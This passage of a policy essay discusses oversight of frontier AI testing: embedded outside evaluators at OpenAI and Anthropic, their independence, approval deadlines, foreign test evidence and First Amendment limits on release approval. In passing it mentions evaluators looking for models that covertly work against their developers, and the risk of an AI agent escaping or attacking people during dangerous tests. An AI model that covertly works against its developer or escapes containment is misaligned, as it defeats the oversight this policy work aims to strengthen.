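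Developers could still influence the result through the choice of test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory checks before release because CAISI would develop the missing test methods with the companies it would be evaluating. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since the companies know their models best. CAISI could publish the companies' suggestions and its reasons for accepting them, while keeping the test questions secret.

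### Embedded evaluators

The dispute over embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer, shows how hard it is to be independent of a company that controls access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. By early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people interviewed for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

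Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because an evaluator who learns how OpenAI trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. But the details that explain a model's dangerous behaviour may be the ones the company considers most valuable.

Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another problem. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

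OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes the first work planned for the four outside groups it has signed up. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developer. METR will study one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

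Altman had promised "employee-like access", and these terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

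OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The terms do give evaluators some protection. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that, in making some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, they had considered the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders. Any evaluator that needed an invitation to do its work would feel the same pressure.

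Employees can feel a similar pressure. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

A law could remove much of this dependence. The authority would choose the evaluator, developers would pay fees into a common fund, and the evaluator would have a legal right to see the records it needed for the test. The authority would rule on redactions, and the evaluator could give it the full report even if the public saw a shorter one. Developers could then no longer cut off an evaluator's income or access because of a harsh report. The authority still could if it wanted to please the industry, so evaluators would need fixed terms, and the authority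 would need to publish its reasons for any dismissal.

### Deadlines, appeals and foreign tests

The FDA's history shows the danger of granting approval automatically when a deadline passes. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave the agency 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. This worked because she was stubborn and right, but a less scrupulous official could use the same method to delay a company indefinitely.

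Nobody can recall published weights, so if the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on a release, the application should count as refused, and the developer should be able to challenge the refusal in court immediately. For tests, the rule should depend on the hazard. A mild test could go ahead if the regulator hasn't replied by the deadline, but a long hacking run should wait for written consent.

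The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model. A judge could check whether officials had followed their own criteria and treated competitors alike, although lawyers and experts would need security clearances if the benchmarks were classified. Orders to stop a dangerous test should take effect at once, with a hearing afterwards, because an AI agent could attack someone before a hearing was over.

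An authority could also use tests done abroad, since repeating a dangerous test in every country would cost more and increase the total risk of an escape. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that American developers already work with Britain's AI Security Institute and have signed the EU's code of practice.

The safest approach is for each country to accept test evidence from abroad but make its own decision about release. An American authority, for example, could rely on British transcripts if they came from the same version of the model and included the failed runs. Keeping test questions secret need not prevent this. MINT Research describes work by Google DeepMind in which the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and its researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. But a developer could take its riskiest tests to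 the country with the weakest rules, and its AI agents could attack people anywhere from there. Authorities should therefore refuse evidence from sites that do not meet an agreed safety standard.

### Does a limit on release restrict speech?

In the United States, a release approval could also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model is a form of publishing, courts could resist release approval too.

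The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to post strong encryption code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged them, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that they were an unconstitutional restraint, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed judges to consider what the code does.

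Weights are a harder case because nobody can read them as an explanation, which suggests that they are more like a machine than a text. A developer would reply that nobody can read a film file either, and the First Amendment protects films. The type of release may matter too. Posting weights online looks more like publishing than does selling access to an agent that operates other people's computers.

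The reason for a refusal could decide whether it survives a legal challenge. A limit on models that explain how to make a pathogen is more open to challenge than a limit on agents that break into computers, because it restricts what a model tells people rather than what it does. The government would still have a very strong interest in preventing that help. An authority that refused a model because of its political answers would almost certainly lose in court. Critics with different politics fear this misuse. The Center for American Progress worries about secret demands over content, and the James Madison Institute, which prefers voluntary testing, warns that officials could hold models "hostage for political concessions".

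The answer also affects the choice of deadline. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film. If that rule applied to AI, a missed deadline could not count as a refusal. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require these procedures for a park permit that was unrelated to what speakers said, as long as officials followed clear standards and courts could review their decisions. A release approval based only on dangerous capabilities would have a reasonable chance of falling under this looser rule, but a cautious Congress could still require the government to go to a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill does.

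A limit on testing raises fewer First Amendment problems than a limit on release. Running an agent on an isolated network publishes nothing, and rules about network connections, guards and insurance resemble laboratory safety rules. The legal risk increases if a permit covers researchers who only question a chatbot, or if the authority forbids testers to publish what they find. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so OpenAI can ask for similar secrecy in a contract. A ban on advertising a model as government-tested is legally safer because the government can forbid misleading advertising.

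American courts could therefore uphold a testing permit and strike down release approval. Developers would then need permission to run dangerous tests but could release untested models without approval. A testing permit is most likely to do more harm than good in that situation. Congress could guard against this by making the testing permit requirement lapse if a court strikes down release approval.
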